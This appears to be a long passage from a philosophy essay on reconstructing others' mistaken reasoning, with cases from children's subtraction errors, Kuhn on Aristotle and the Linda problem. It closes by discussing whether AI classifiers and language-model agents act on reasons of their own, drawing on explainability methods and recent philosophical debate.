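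One answer is seldom enough to identify a bug. Schoenfeld's list includes another bug in which the pupil adds ten to the top digit when she needs to borrow, but does not take one from the next column. Brown and Kurt VanLehn later described a third, in which she takes one from the next column but forgets to add the ten, and then subtracts the smaller digit from the larger. The table shows the answer each procedure gives to four problems.

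| Procedure | 143 − 28 | 352 − 138 | 503 − 267 | 587 − 234 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct subtraction | 115 | 214 | 236 | 353 |
| Smaller digit from larger | 125 | 226 | 364 | 353 |
| Adds ten, takes nothing from the next column | 125 | 224 | 346 | 353 |
| Takes one from the next column, adds no ten | 115 | 216 | 234 | 353 |

All of these pupils would give the same answer to the last problem, because it involves no borrowing. On the first problem, pupils with either of the first two bugs would give the same answer, and the pupil with the third bug would get it right by luck, since 8 − 3 and 13 − 8 are both 5. The answer 226 fits only one of the bugs in the table, but it could also come from a pupil who adds the ten, takes nothing from the next column and miscalculates 12 − 8 as 6. If the teacher's hypothesis is right, the pupil should write 364 for 503 − 267. If she does, the slip becomes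 a much less likely explanation.

Brown and Burton compared the bugs on their list with the work of 1,325 pupils, who had each done 15 subtractions. More than 20% of the answer sheets matched a single bug exactly, and another 20% were strongly consistent with a bug but did not match it perfectly. The analysis also revealed new bugs. For example, 107 pupils who were previously known only to have scored 60% had gone wrong on all six problems that involved borrowing from a zero.

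An exact match on a whole test is hard to get by accident. Brown and VanLehn (1980), in *Repair Theory*, say that a pupil has a bug only if it would produce all of her answers, and they attribute unsystematic errors to slips. But Orey and Burton (1992), in *The Trouble With Error Patterns*, report that diagnostic programs failed to diagnose about half of the children they analysed. Scott (1995) says that models which give each pupil a single bug have failed to explain why bugs are so unstable. Because of this instability, a reconstruction that is right about one test may be wrong about the same pupil a few days later.

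Suppose the pupil does write 364. Her teacher has found the rule and can predict her answers, but may still wonder how anyone could think this was subtraction. Part of the explanation is that the rule often works. According to the TIMES Project, an Australian set of teaching materials, when no digit in the bottom number is larger than the one above it, you just subtract in each column. The pupil's rule and the correct one then give the same answer, so a child who had practised only such problems would have found that her rule always worked.

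The words we use for subtraction may also help to make the rule look right. The difference between 2 and 8 really is 6, and it is natural to call the answer to a subtraction "the difference". If we cover up the other columns and ask for the difference between the two digits that are left, 6 looks like the obvious answer. The trouble is that the columns have to be added together again, and then it matters which digit was on top:

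352 − 138 = (300 − 100) + (50 − 30) + (2 − 8) = 200 + 20 − 6 = 214

The pupil writes 200 + 20 + 6 where she needed 200 + 20 − 6, so her answer is 12 too large. In the other problem she writes 300 + 60 + 4 where she needed 300 − 60 − 4. A teacher who notices the missing minus signs knows what is wrong with the pupil's step and can also see why it is tempting.

Brown and VanLehn explain the same bug differently. They imagine a pupil who has never learned the rule for borrowing, or has forgotten it. When she reaches 2 − 8, she knows she can't do it and gets stuck. She then tries a repair, and one natural repair is to swap the digits. Other pupils leave the column blank, abandon the problem or write 0, perhaps reasoning that someone who has two apples and loses eight has none left. Brown and VanLehn treat the ways of getting stuck and the repairs as separate parts of their theory, which lets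 them derive many bugs from a few assumptions.

So two pupils could give the same answer to every problem and still be thinking differently. One believes that subtraction means finding the difference in each column, while the other knows that something has gone wrong and is doing her best. A teacher might tell them apart by asking how sure they are, or by watching for a pause at the first column that needs borrowing. She could also ask them for 358 − 132, which has the same column differences as 352 − 138. Both would answer 226 again. But the new problem starts with more and takes away less, so its answer should be larger, and a pupil who sees this now has a reason to doubt her method.

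An observer can also find the rule behind someone's mistakes and make accurate predictions without understanding why the rule seemed right to that person. *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling* (Brown, Burton and colleagues, 1977) describes a boy who, when a column came to ten or more, wrote down the digit he should have carried and forgot the other one. For much of the school year, his teacher thought his arithmetic was random. When he answered 3,191 to a word problem that required adding 2,975 and 1,828, the teacher saw only the answer and assumed that he had trouble with word problems too. He made the same mistake in multiplication, where he got 24 for 68 × 46. The rule explains all of these answers, but it is much harder to see why it looked right to him.

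### Aristotle's physics

These pupils have learned most of a procedure that their teachers already know. The American historian of science Thomas Kuhn (1922–1996) faced a less familiar case in 1947, when he was a graduate student in physics preparing lectures on the history of mechanics. He describes the episode in the preface to *The Essential Tension* (1977). He read Aristotle's *Physics* to see how much of Newton's mechanics Aristotle had known, and concluded that Aristotle had known almost none of it and that much of what he said about motion was wrong. But Aristotle had been a superb observer of animals and had founded the study of logic. Kuhn found it strange that such an able thinker could have done so badly on this one subject, and began to suspect that he had misread him.

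The book began to make sense when he stopped assuming that Aristotle meant by "motion" what Newton meant. Aristotle's word covers every kind of change from one condition to another, including a stone's fall, an acorn's growth into an oak and a sick man's recovery. A thing's position is then rather like one of its qualities, and a stone that falls to the ground is reaching its proper condition, much as the man does when he gets well. He was no longer surprised that Aristotle was so interested in where a motion ends and said so little about speed at an instant.

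Kuhn thought this also explained why Aristotle rejected the possibility of empty space. Aristotle held that qualities can't exist without some matter to have them. If position is like a quality, there can't be a position with no matter in it, so empty space is as absurd as a square circle. We can follow this argument without accepting its premises. Kuhn advised students to look first for the apparent absurdities in a great thinker's work and to ask how a sensible person could have written them. He warned that once those passages make sense, others that had seemed easy may turn out to mean something different.

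That warning also provides a test. An ingenious excuse for one odd remark would have given Kuhn no reason to expect a better reading of the rest of the book. The new meaning of "motion" did help him make better sense of the rest. This is a bit like a pupil writing 364 when we expected her to.

The physicist Carlo Rovelli defended Aristotle in another way, arguing in 2015 that Aristotle's physics is a good approximation for objects moving through air or water, where heavier things of the same shape do fall faster. This helps explain why Aristotle's claims survived for so long, since people who checked them against falling leaves and sinking stones would often have found them correct. But Aristotle did not know modern fluid mechanics, so its equations can't have been among his reasons. Rovelli's account is mostly about why Aristotle's conclusions worked, whereas Kuhn was trying to recover the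 reasons Aristotle had for them.

### How much error to attribute

Kuhn's advice to look for a sensible person behind an absurd sentence is a form of charity, the presumption that a speaker is mostly right, which Davidson's interpreter extended to Kurt. If we applied it without restraint, no pupil would ever count as mistaken. When a pupil answers 226 to "352 − 138", we could say that she means the number we get by subtracting the smaller digit from the larger in each column, which makes her answer correct. Davidson denied that the aim was to make all error disappear, but a rule of maximising agreement gives us little guidance about which errors to leave in.

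Richard Grandy suggested a better rule in *Reference, Meaning, and Belief* (1973). In his example, Paul arrives at a party and says, "The man with a martini is a philosopher." Paul can see a man drinking from a martini glass, but the glass contains water and the man is not a philosopher. The only person with a real martini is a philosopher, but he is out of sight in the garden. It is far more natural to say that Paul has made an understandable mistake about the man he can see than to take him to be talking about the man in the garden. The second reading would make his remark true, but Paul has no idea that the man in the garden exists.

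Grandy's rule, the principle of humanity, is to assume that other people's beliefs and desires are connected with one another, and with the world, in much the way that ours are. We therefore attribute to people the errors that someone in their position could understandably make. We would say that the subtraction pupil is wrong, since children who learn on easy problems often apply a method where it no longer works. Humanity seems the better rule for understanding mistakes, because it involves working out how a person came to hold a belief, while charity is mainly about whether the belief is true.

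But the principle of humanity also has a weakness, because it starts from the connections we would make ourselves. Kuhn first read Aristotle's words as a modern physicist would have meant them, which is why he found so many blunders. We may have to learn a good deal about a person's position before we know which mistakes are understandable in it.

In *Rationality and Charity* (1983), Paul Thagard and Richard Nisbett warned against explaining every mistake away. They compared principles of charity of different strengths and argued that the strong ones get in the way of understanding people and helping them reason better. For example, a teacher who always found a way to interpret her pupils' subtraction as correct would never teach them to borrow. Thagard and Nisbett defended a moderate principle, which allows us to conclude that people have reasoned badly if we have good empirical grounds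 for it.

### Linda the bank teller

Psychologists have argued for decades over whether a common answer to the Linda problem comes from a bad inference or a reasonable reading of the question. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) made the problem famous. Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, and as a student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. Participants ranked eight statements about her by probability. One was that she is a bank teller, and another was that she is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement.

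The second statement can't be more probable than the first, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Mathematicians call this the conjunction rule, P(A and B) ≤ P(B). Yet most people rank the feminist bank teller higher. Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, put the proportion at 80–90%. Charness, Karni and Levin (2010) give Tversky and Kahneman's figure as 85% for a version with only the two statements. Tversky and Kahneman found the error among experts as well as lay people. Their participants ranged from undergraduates who had never studied statistics to doctoral students with several advanced courses in probability.

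Tversky and Kahneman thought people were judging how well Linda fits each description and treating the result as a probability. They had asked a separate group of 88 students to rank the statements by how much Linda resembles a typical member of each class, and 85% put the feminist first, the feminist bank teller second and the bank teller last. That ranking breaks no rule, since the extra detail does make the description more like Linda. It becomes a mistake only when someone offers it as an answer about probability. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould knew the right answer, but said that a little voice in his head kept shouting, "but she can't just be a bank teller; read the description." Linda's description still seemed to him like a reason to think the feminist bank teller more probable, though he didn't believe it was one.

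Hertwig and Gigerenzer argue that many people are sensibly answering a different question. In everyday use, "probable" has several meanings, including "plausible" and "credible". Listeners usually assume that speakers tell them things for a reason. But if "probable" has its mathematical meaning, the description of Linda is irrelevant, because we could compare the two statements without reading it. So participants may conclude that the experimenter is asking which statement is more plausible given the description, and then the feminist bank teller is a reasonable choice.

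To test this, Hertwig and Gigerenzer gave the problem to 18 students at the University of Munich, and 15 of them broke the conjunction rule. The students then had to explain the problem to an imaginary person who did not know the German word for "probability". Only seven of their 39 paraphrases were mathematical, such as "frequency" or "percentage". Of the 15 students who had broken the rule, 12 gave no mathematical paraphrase. Two of the three who had not broken it gave at least one.

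This shows that many participants don't treat the question as an exercise in probability theory, but not why they answered as they did. The students paraphrased the word after doing the ranking, so someone who had judged by resemblance might well have said afterwards that the question was about plausibility. The answer is also still wrong under some of the word's everyday meanings. A more detailed story can be more credible, but it can't be more likely to be true, since Linda can't be a feminist bank teller without being a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman point out that the rule holds even in several unorthodox theories of probability and belief.

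They had also tried versions that leave less room for misreading. When they asked which statement people would rather bet $10 on, 56% still chose the feminist bank teller. In case people took "Linda is a bank teller" to imply that she is not a feminist, they also tried a statement that she is a bank teller "whether or not" she is active in the movement, and 57% still made the error. Finally, they showed 58 students an argument for each answer. The correct argument said that every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The mistaken one said that Linda resembles an active feminist more than she resembles a bank teller, and 65% of the students found it more convincing.

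Asking for numbers instead of probabilities makes the error less common. Hertwig and Gigerenzer told participants about 200 women who fit Linda's description and asked how many are bank tellers and how many are feminist bank tellers. They say that "how many" has only a mathematical meaning, so people stop misreading the question. But picturing 200 women could also help people notice that every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, and so reason better. We can't tell from the drop in errors alone which of these happened.

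*The conjunction fallacy and the many meanings of and* (Hertwig, Benz and Krauss, 2008) discusses how the word "and" can also mislead people. A job notice for cooks and drivers is for people who can do either job, so "bank tellers and feminists" might suggest everyone in either group. A sentence about one woman is harder to read that way. Hertwig and Kahneman tested these ideas together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter, in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects* (2001). Asking about numbers did not remove the error by itself. The clearer wordings Hertwig had proposed did, but only when the researchers also took the unrelated statements off the list, and the two sides still disagreed about why.

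Gigerenzer (1991), in *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear*, had gone further and claimed that most so-called errors in judging probability do not violate probability theory. One of his reasons is that some statisticians apply the theory only to repeated events, not to a single case like Linda. His claim seems too generous to the 65% who preferred the argument from resemblance, but Tversky and Kahneman's account is probably too harsh on people who thought the question was about plausibility. The evidence suggests that some participants misread the question and others reasoned badly, and that one ranking can't show which a given person did. If someone says that five of the 200 women are bank tellers and 20 are feminist bank tellers, it is very hard to interpret the answer in a way that makes it correct.

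### Wood sellers and logical aliens

In all these cases we can find something that made the mistake attractive. In his *Remarks on the Foundations of Mathematics*, Wittgenstein describes a case where this is much harder. People pile timber in heaps of different heights and charge for each heap by the area of ground it covers. They even justify this by saying that, of course, anyone who buys more timber must pay more.

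Suppose 24 equal blocks are stacked four high. The stack covers six squares of ground and costs six coins. If we restack the same blocks two high, they cover 12 squares and cost 12 coins. Wittgenstein considers using a demonstration like this to try to convince the sellers. But they might just reply that now it is a lot of wood and costs more. He thinks we would then probably say that they don't mean the same by "a lot of wood" as we do, and that they have a quite different system of payment.

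We know the sellers' rule and can predict their prices exactly, but we still can't see why anyone would sell wood this way. As with the subtraction pupil, we could try to explain how the mistake arose. Perhaps all the heaps used to be the same height, so area was a good measure of the amount of wood, and the sellers kept the rule after the heights began to vary. That would make their mistake intelligible, but people who had made it should be at least a little embarrassed when we rearrange the blocks, and these sellers are not. Or perhaps they are charging rent for the ground. That would explain the prices, but then it is odd that they talk about buying more timber.

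Barry Stroud argued in 1965 that the wood sellers seem intelligible only because Wittgenstein tells us so little about them. Suppose a seller who wants to be rich would spend the morning spreading out his heaps, or a man who needs 24 blocks for a wall would pay double for the flatter stack. The sellers then become stranger with every detail. If they wouldn't do these things, they know how much wood there is, and the pricing looks more like a custom than a belief about quantity.

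Frege had imagined a more extreme case in the foreword to his *Basic Laws of Arithmetic* (1893), in which we meet beings whose laws of thought flatly contradict ours. Those of his contemporaries who regarded logic as a description of how people think would have had to say that one set of laws holds for those beings and another for us. Frege said he would call their thinking "a hitherto unknown kind of madness". Wittgenstein complained that Frege never said what this madness would be like.

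Suppose that a being accepts that all the logs are wet and that this is one of the logs, and concludes that this log is not wet. If it does so once, we can put it down to a slip, but if it always does so, we should begin to wonder whether the word we have been translating as "not" means something else. If a new translation makes all its other remarks sensible, then the being reasons much as we do. If no translation helps, we have little reason to think that it is drawing conclusions at all. This suggests that we could never be in a good position to say that we had met a being that consistently reasons in this way, though it doesn't prove that there could be none.

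We can understand a mistaken step only if we share enough of the reasoning around it. Peter denies that every vixen is a vixen, but we share most of his other reasoning. The subtraction pupil also gets most of her arithmetic right, and without that we could not have worked out which part was wrong.

### Telling a reconstruction from an invention

It is surprisingly easy to invent a convincing explanation of an error. Brown, Burton and colleagues built a game called BUGGY, in which teachers diagnosed the bug in a computer-simulated pupil's arithmetic. One team saw that the program made 17 + 5 equal 13. They decided that when a column came to more than nine, the pupil added the two digits of its total. Here 7 + 5 is 12, 1 + 2 is 3, and the 1 from the tens column makes 13. Brown, Burton and colleagues could explain how a child might pick up this habit, by writing the carried digit under the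 wrong column. But the diagnosis was wrong. On the team's theory, 21 + 39 should be 51, but the program answered 15. It also answered 21 for 51 + 1,707. A pupil who added up all the digits would give all three answers.

The team had first tested problems too similar to the original one. Both theories give 15 for 18 + 6, for example. The team had a rule that fitted the evidence and a good explanation of why it would appeal to a child, but they still needed a problem that could show their theory was wrong.

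A good reconstruction of a mistaken argument should therefore meet several conditions:

1. It starts from what the reasoner believed and uses her words as she uses them elsewhere.
2. It accounts for the particular mistake she made and for the similar questions she gets right.
3. It leads us to expect answers that rival explanations do not, and she gives those answers.
4. It shows what made the bad step look good, for example by finding cases in which the same step works.
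5. There is some evidence that this is what moved her, and not just something that could have moved someone.

A short test can show that the subtraction hypothesis meets the first three conditions, and the easy problems help with the fourth. The fifth is the hardest to meet, because a pupil who believes in her rule writes the same digits as one who is improvising.

We should suspect that an interpreter has invented the reasoning if it depends on things the reasoner didn't know, as it would if we claimed that Aristotle was relying on the equations of fluid mechanics. We should also be suspicious if the explanation needs a new assumption every time the reasoner gives an unexpected answer, and more so if the interpreter can't name any answer that would count against it. Another bad sign is that the explanation makes the reasoner look cleverer than the rest of her work suggests. In the Linda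 problem, we can ask whether a participant who supposedly took "probable" to mean "plausible" would change her answer once someone made the question clear.

We can show the reasoner our reconstruction and ask whether it is right. If she rejects it and can say what she was thinking, that is good evidence that we have made a mistake. Her agreement is weaker evidence that we are right. For example, a child who hears a teacher explain her answer may agree to be polite, or because the explanation sounds better than anything she had in mind.

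## Whether AI systems have reasons of their own

A bank uses a computer program to decide who gets a loan, and the program rejects Steve's application. When he asks why, the bank sends him a list of the facts about him that most affected the decision, with his debts at the top. If a human loan officer had refused him, his debts would probably have been her reason. It is less clear whether they are the program's reason or just a cause of its output, as a stuck valve can cause a cold radiator.

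Steve is an example from Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), *Justifiability and AI*. His bank's program is a classifier, which sorts cases into categories such as "approve" and "refuse". Many classifiers are neural networks, which learn from past cases by adjusting a great many numbers called weights. Nobody can read the weights and see how a decision came about, so engineers often use a second program to explain it. A popular one, LIME, builds a much simpler model that gives the same answer as the network in Steve's case. The simple model gives each fact a fixed score for importance, and the bank reports these scores as the explanation.

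Suppose, to keep the sums easy, that the network in effect works out the following score, with income and debt in thousands of pounds, and approves anyone who gets at least 20:

score = income − debt² ÷ 10

Steve earns 30 and owes 20, so his score is 30 − 40 = −10. Another applicant, Stacey, earns 15 and owes 5, so hers is 15 − 2.5 = 12.5. The bank refuses them both. For someone with figures close to Steve's, another thousand of debt lowers the score by about four points, and another thousand of income raises it by one. For someone like Stacey, another thousand of debt lowers the score by only about one point. Steve and Stacey would therefore get different explanations, although the network used the same formula for both.

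Steve's explanation could also mislead him. It implies that he could gain the 30 points he needs by reducing his debts by 7.5, to 12.5. But his score would then be only about 14.4, and the bank would refuse him again. He would have to reduce his debts to 10.

Another method, SHAP, divides the result among the inputs, much as friends might divide a taxi fare. In an example from Babic and colleagues, the ride costs $10 if Alice calls the taxi, and Bob adds $10 if he joins her. If Bob calls it, the ride costs $15 because his rating is worse, and Alice adds $5. Averaged over the two orders, Alice's share is $7.50 and Bob's is $12.50. These shares are reasonable, but they don't explain why Alice and Bob wanted a taxi.

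Steve's debts are an explanatory reason for the refusal, and they may be a normative reason to doubt that he will repay. But if the network has no motivating reasons, Steve can learn what caused the refusal and there is nothing more for him to understand.

### Beliefs and desires for a machine

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1942–2024) pointed out that the easiest way to predict a chess computer's moves is to treat it as a rational opponent, which he called taking the intentional stance. We assume that it wants to win and knows the rules, then work out what it ought to do. We could try to predict its next move from the currents in its circuits (the physical stance) or from its program (the design stance), but either would take much longer.

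In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, Zerilli (2022) takes this stance towards classifiers. His example is a network that uses 80 facts about a prisoner to estimate the risk of reoffending. Its "beliefs" are these facts and the generalisations it learned in training. One such generalisation might be that prisoners over 21 whose offence rated above 8 out of 10 for severity are high-risk, and everyone else is low-risk. Its "desire" is to give each prisoner a score. Someone who knew all this could predict that the network will classify an 18-year-old whose offence rated 7 as low-risk.

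When Zerilli attributes beliefs to a network, he means that something plays the same role in explaining its behaviour as beliefs play in explaining ours, not that it literally has them. He thinks this is usually enough for judging whether a decision was justified, because we ask no more of people. When a council bans tall buildings, we want to know the two or three considerations that influenced most of the councillors, and we don't examine their brains to find out. A network that takes over a human job should normally meet the same standard.

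A short rule can predict a network's scores, though, without being the rule that the network uses. If older prisoners usually have more convictions, a rule about age might predict the scores of a network that uses the number of convictions but not age. Zerilli agrees that the explanation must name the factors that actually produced the outcome. But his test is whether we could reliably predict the same outcome from the named factors if events were replayed, and the rule about age could pass that test.

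In *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Baum and colleagues ask who can be blamed for a bad decision when a program is involved. In their example, Herbert hires managers for a company, and a program ranks April, a Black woman, last. If the program is biased and makes the decision alone, there may be nobody April can fairly blame. Herbert should therefore decide, with the program only advising him. But we can't fairly blame him for taking bad advice if he couldn't have known what was behind it, so he needs an explanation. Baum and colleagues argue that reason explanations suit him best, citing cases where he and the program disagree. Suppose he thinks April is the best applicant, and the program's explanation is that she has never managed a team. He can weigh this against what he knows about her, such as that she ran a charity for three years.

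This is a good argument that reasons would be useful to Herbert, but it doesn't show that the program has any. He could weigh the point about managing a team just as well if he had read it in an anonymous note. And if the program's output was actually due to April's race, the point about managing a team would hide that from him. *The Reasons of AI Systems*, a later talk by Schmidt, Baum and colleagues, defends the stronger claim that it can be fitting to explain a system's outputs by its own practical reasons. Their first premise is that people use AI systems for the good results they get from them. That is also true of thermometers, so the argument depends heavily on its other premises.

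### Graff's reply

In *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, Graff (2025) answers both proposals. He divides philosophical views about reason explanations into two main families and argues that neither fits these systems.

On the causal or dispositional views, which include Davidson's, an agent's reasons depend on states that cause the action or dispose the agent to perform it. Graff's argument about these views is roughly as follows:

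1. Having a motivating reason involves a normative attitude, such as treating a consideration as counting in favour of what one does.
2. On these views, the agent's causal or dispositional states must be what gives it this attitude.
3. It is unclear how the states of a black-box model could do so.
4. So these views don't support the claim that explanations of the model give its reasons.

The first premise is hard to deny, since a cause need not be a reason. Seeing Sylvia caused the man to drop his tea, but it wasn't his reason for dropping it. The second premise states what these views are committed to, so the dispute is about the third. A loan officer shows that she treats debt as counting against a loan by defending the policy, or by withdrawing the objection if someone shows her that the debt isn't Steve's. All the network does is lower the score when the debt figure rises. One could reply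 that some accounts of inference require only a built-in rule, but those rules apply to thoughts, and we don't yet know whether the network has any. Graff says only that the matter is unclear, which doesn't prove the other side wrong but leaves them with something to explain.

His argument about the second family, the interpretative views, is stronger:

1. A reason explanation shows a decision in a positive light from the decision-maker's perspective.
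2. Whoever gives the explanation must therefore be able to say, accurately, why the decision-maker would see the decision that way.
3. The explanation also assumes that the decision-maker has concerns and beliefs that we can recognise.
4. Black-box models, and the methods for explaining them, don't meet these conditions.
5. So these methods don't give reason explanations.

This is close to Anscombe's demand that the man who wants a saucer of mud should tell us what is good about it. If Steve asks a loan officer why his debts matter, she can say that people who owe a lot often fail to repay and that the bank then loses money. LIME can't answer that question. An engineer could, but would be describing the bank's concerns. Zerilli admits that the goal of a risk-scoring network may amount to doing what it does, and thinks that is enough if it helps us predict the scores, but such a goal doesn't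 show what would be good about refusing Steve.

Better methods might solve part of the problem. For example, *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons* (2025) draws on a formal theory of reasons to make sense of networks. But no method can reveal concerns that a network doesn't have. If Graff is right, we can explain what a classifier does by its causes but can't understand it as we understand a person who acts for reasons. He also warns that talk of reasons may give users false expectations and lead them to rely on these systems too much.

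### Reasons that commit the person who gives them

Someone who thinks machines have reasons of their own might say that people's explanations are no better. The psychologist Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people which of two faces they found more attractive, then secretly swapped the photographs and asked them to justify their choice. Most didn't notice, and sincerely gave reasons for choosing a face they had rejected.

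Peters, in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, replies that when people give reasons, they often go on to think and act in ways that fit them. A manager who says she rejected one applicant for lack of experience can expect criticism if she then hires someone with even less, so she has a motive to be consistent. Even the people Johansson's team had fooled tended to choose the face they had given reasons for when they saw the same faces again. Programs that explain classifiers have no such effect on the classifiers. In Steve's explanation, debt was four times as important as income, and in Stacey's the two were equally important, but the network will not change to remove the difference.

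This doesn't make what people say about their past choices true. The manager's later consistency is only weak evidence of why she rejected the last applicant. It matters more for predicting what she will do next, or for holding her to what she said.

According to Taylor (2023), *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, a good explanation depends on who is asking and why. An engineer who asks about a stolen car may want to know how the glass broke, but the thief's friend, who treats him as a rational being, wants to know why he did it. An applicant turned down by an automated system may need only to know what he could change. If he learns that he was refused for having no long history of loans, he can do something about it. But Taylor thinks that many of our purposes in asking about automated decisions call for reasons, which are difficult or impossible to extract from these systems. She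 recommends judging the systems by their outcomes.

Babic and colleagues likewise propose asking for justification instead of explanation. They argue that explaining a decision requires motivating reasons, whereas justifying it requires only normative reasons, which are the most that methods such as LIME can supply. An appeal court, for example, checks for errors and whether the stated reasons are sound, without trying to discover the trial judge's true motives. They think we can trust a program that allocates donated organs without understanding it, as we trust paracetamol, if it is reliable and the benefits and harms of using it are ethically acceptable. *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability* similarly denies that a system needs motivations to provide the justifying reasons that the law requires.

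To show that understanding doesn't guarantee trust, they imagine an organ-allocation program that is fair and easy to understand, except that it lowers a patient's chances by a tenth for driving a red sports car. Their example suggests a difficulty, because someone who looked only at which patients received organs might never notice this rule. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, adds that even people who care only about outcomes should often want explanations, because problems with human oversight can worsen the overall results even when the AI system is more accurate.

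If justification is enough, Steve could learn that the bank was right to refuse him without knowing anything about how the network works. That might satisfy a regulator, but Steve still wouldn't understand the system that refused him.

### Models that answer objections

These arguments are mostly about classifiers, which produce a result and stop. Large language models are also neural networks, but companies train them to predict the next piece of text and then to give answers that people rate highly. They can discuss their decisions, and when used as agents, they can plan a task and carry it out over many steps.

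Suppose an AI agent handles Steve's next application. It reads his file and recommends refusing him because of his debts. Steve objects that more than half of the debt belongs to another man with the same name. The agent checks the record, finds the mistake and recommends approval. If someone asks why debt matters at all, it explains the risk of missed repayments.

This agent answers the further "why" questions that Graff's interpretative views require. We would still need to know that its answers are accurate, because a model's stated reasons can differ from what produced its output. The agent also meets some of Peters's concerns. Steve can remind it of what it said, and it will often stick to that because its earlier answers are part of the text it is continuing. But another copy that handles Stacey's application tomorrow won't have those answers unless someone has saved them.

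*Against Coercion* (2026) suggests that current language models arguably already respond to reasons to some extent. It uses a modest standard from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, under which an agent is weakly responsive to reasons if, in at least one other situation, it would recognise a sufficient reason to act differently and act on it. Steve's agent seems to meet this standard. But the classifier would also have changed its answer if someone had corrected the debt figure, so only the requirement that the agent recognise the reason excludes it.

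A more useful difference is that the classifier can respond only to the facts on its form, while the agent could respond if Steve said that his employer closed yesterday or that he is about to inherit a house, without anyone having written a rule for either. Heal argued that almost anything can be relevant to anything else, so this flexibility is much better evidence of reasoning than a single changed answer.

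On Brandom's view, making a claim requires knowing what supports it and what follows from it. *There Are No Aliens in the Space of Reasons* (Marchettoni, 2025) uses that view to argue that an AI system can count as a rational agent if it can play "the game of giving and asking for reasons", however complex its network is. By that standard, there is a good case that Steve's agent has reasons of its own.

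Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models neither act on reasons nor commit themselves to what they write. He says that probabilities learned from data fully describe how they work, and that picking among likely words at random is not choosing. He is right about the randomness, but a system that probabilities fully describe might still have reasons under another description. People have reasons, and List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, quotes Dennett's reminder that they consist of about a hundred trillion cells, each a "mindless mechanism". Keshet's point about commitment is harder to answer. If the bank's agent wrongly refuses Steve, the bank may have to apologise and pay him, but it is not obvious that anything bad will have happened to the agent.

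In his 2026 dissertation, *Decision-makers without Reasons*, Graff makes the broader objection that no AI system we can foresee will have moral reasons, because such systems don't share our "form of life", Wittgenstein's term for the shared activities and reactions that our use of language is part of. But language models have learned from an enormous amount of human writing about debts and fairness, and it is difficult to say whether this gives them any share in our form of life or only a record of it. Even if it is only a record, the agent might lack a moral reason to treat Steve fairly and still have a reason to believe that the debt isn't his.

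### Thinking only by association

The philosophers Daniel Stoljar and Zhihe Vincent Zhang argued in 2024 that language models don't think at all. Gottlieb and colleagues summarise their argument:

1. If language models think, they are rational.
2. If language models think, they are not rational.
3. So language models do not think.

A rational thinker, in Stoljar and Zhang's sense, is one whose premises usually entail or support its conclusions. They argue that a language model is not a rational thinker because its evidence is about words. It has learned, say, that "France" often follows "Paris is in". If it concludes from this that the city of Paris is in France, it has confused a fact about words with a fact about the world, and most of its other inferences will be just as bad. If it concludes only that the next word is probably "France", it is at best reasoning well about words. They also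 argue that thinking requires being a rational thinker, because if someone never responded correctly to evidence, we would do better to say that they don't think than that they think terribly.

Gottlieb and colleagues reject the first premise because a bad inference is still an inference. That reply works well for a pupil who makes mistakes, but less well for a being that never gets anything right, since we would have little evidence that it was inferring at all. The second premise seems weaker. People who have never been to Paris also learn where it is from texts, and we don't say they are confusing words with cities. Stoljar and Zhang could answer that these people already know what the words refer to. The disagreement would then be about whether a model can learn what words refer to from text.

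Gottlieb and colleagues think that language models, if they think at all, probably think only by association. They propose that a step from one thought to another is probably associative if we can directly change it only by conditioning and not by offering reasons. Their example is someone who vomits after eating lutefisk, a Scandinavian fish dish, and afterwards feels ill whenever she smells it. Learning that the fish had been poisoned, and that lutefisk itself wasn't to blame, won't stop the nausea, but smelling it many times without being sick might.

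They then consider the ways in which we can change a language model:

- We can train it on more text. A toy model that has read only the sentence "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" will write "furiously" after "sleep". After enough of Wikipedia it will write "peacefully". They compare this to an animal that stops salivating at a bell when food no longer follows.
- People can rate its answers. If it calls questions stupid and gets low scores, it will eventually stop, as a dog learns from a shock collar to stay in the yard.
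- We can increase the randomness of its answers. This isn't aimed at any particular step in its thinking, so they don't count it as a direct change.
- We can talk to it.

Talking is the difficult case, because Steve seems to have changed the agent's conclusion by giving it a reason. They reply that a consideration can be someone's motivating reason only if they believe it. A model's beliefs, if it has any, are stored in its weights, and the weights don't change during a conversation. So the agent can't come to believe the consideration Steve offers, and that consideration can't be its reason.

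This reply isn't convincing. Gottlieb and colleagues themselves count passing judgements, as well as standing beliefs, as thoughts, and a conversation does alter a model's temporary internal states. People can also draw conclusions from something they merely suppose, so the agent might infer something from Steve's remark without believing the remark. Gottlieb and colleagues also grant that some of what models do in conversation doesn't look much like association. For example, after seeing that 1 goes with 3, 2 with 5 and 3 with 7, a model can work out that 4 goes with 9.

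If they are right about association, though, we could learn which thoughts lead to which in a model, but it would have no reasons for us to see as good. Similarly, we can explain the nausea of the woman who can't stand lutefisk, but it would be a mistake to ask what her reason for feeling it is. If Stoljar and Zhang are right, a model doesn't even have thoughts, and we can explain it only as we explain other machines.

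### Reasons as the best explanation

Dennett defined an intentional system as anything that is "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance". On this interpretivist view, a system has reasons if attributing them explains its behaviour well, so we can attribute reasons to a model without finding beliefs in its weights.

The view applies differently to Steve's two decision-makers. The formula for the invented classifier predicts every decision exactly, so we gain nothing by adding that the network wants to make safe loans. Zerilli has a better case with a real network, which has no formula that short, but a list of rules might still predict its decisions as well as talk of desires would. We could not use such a list to predict how the AI agent will react to news of another man with Steve's name. If we assume that the agent is trying to find out whether Steve can repay,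 and now thinks the debts may not be Steve's, we can predict that it will check the record and stop citing the debts once it finds the mistake.

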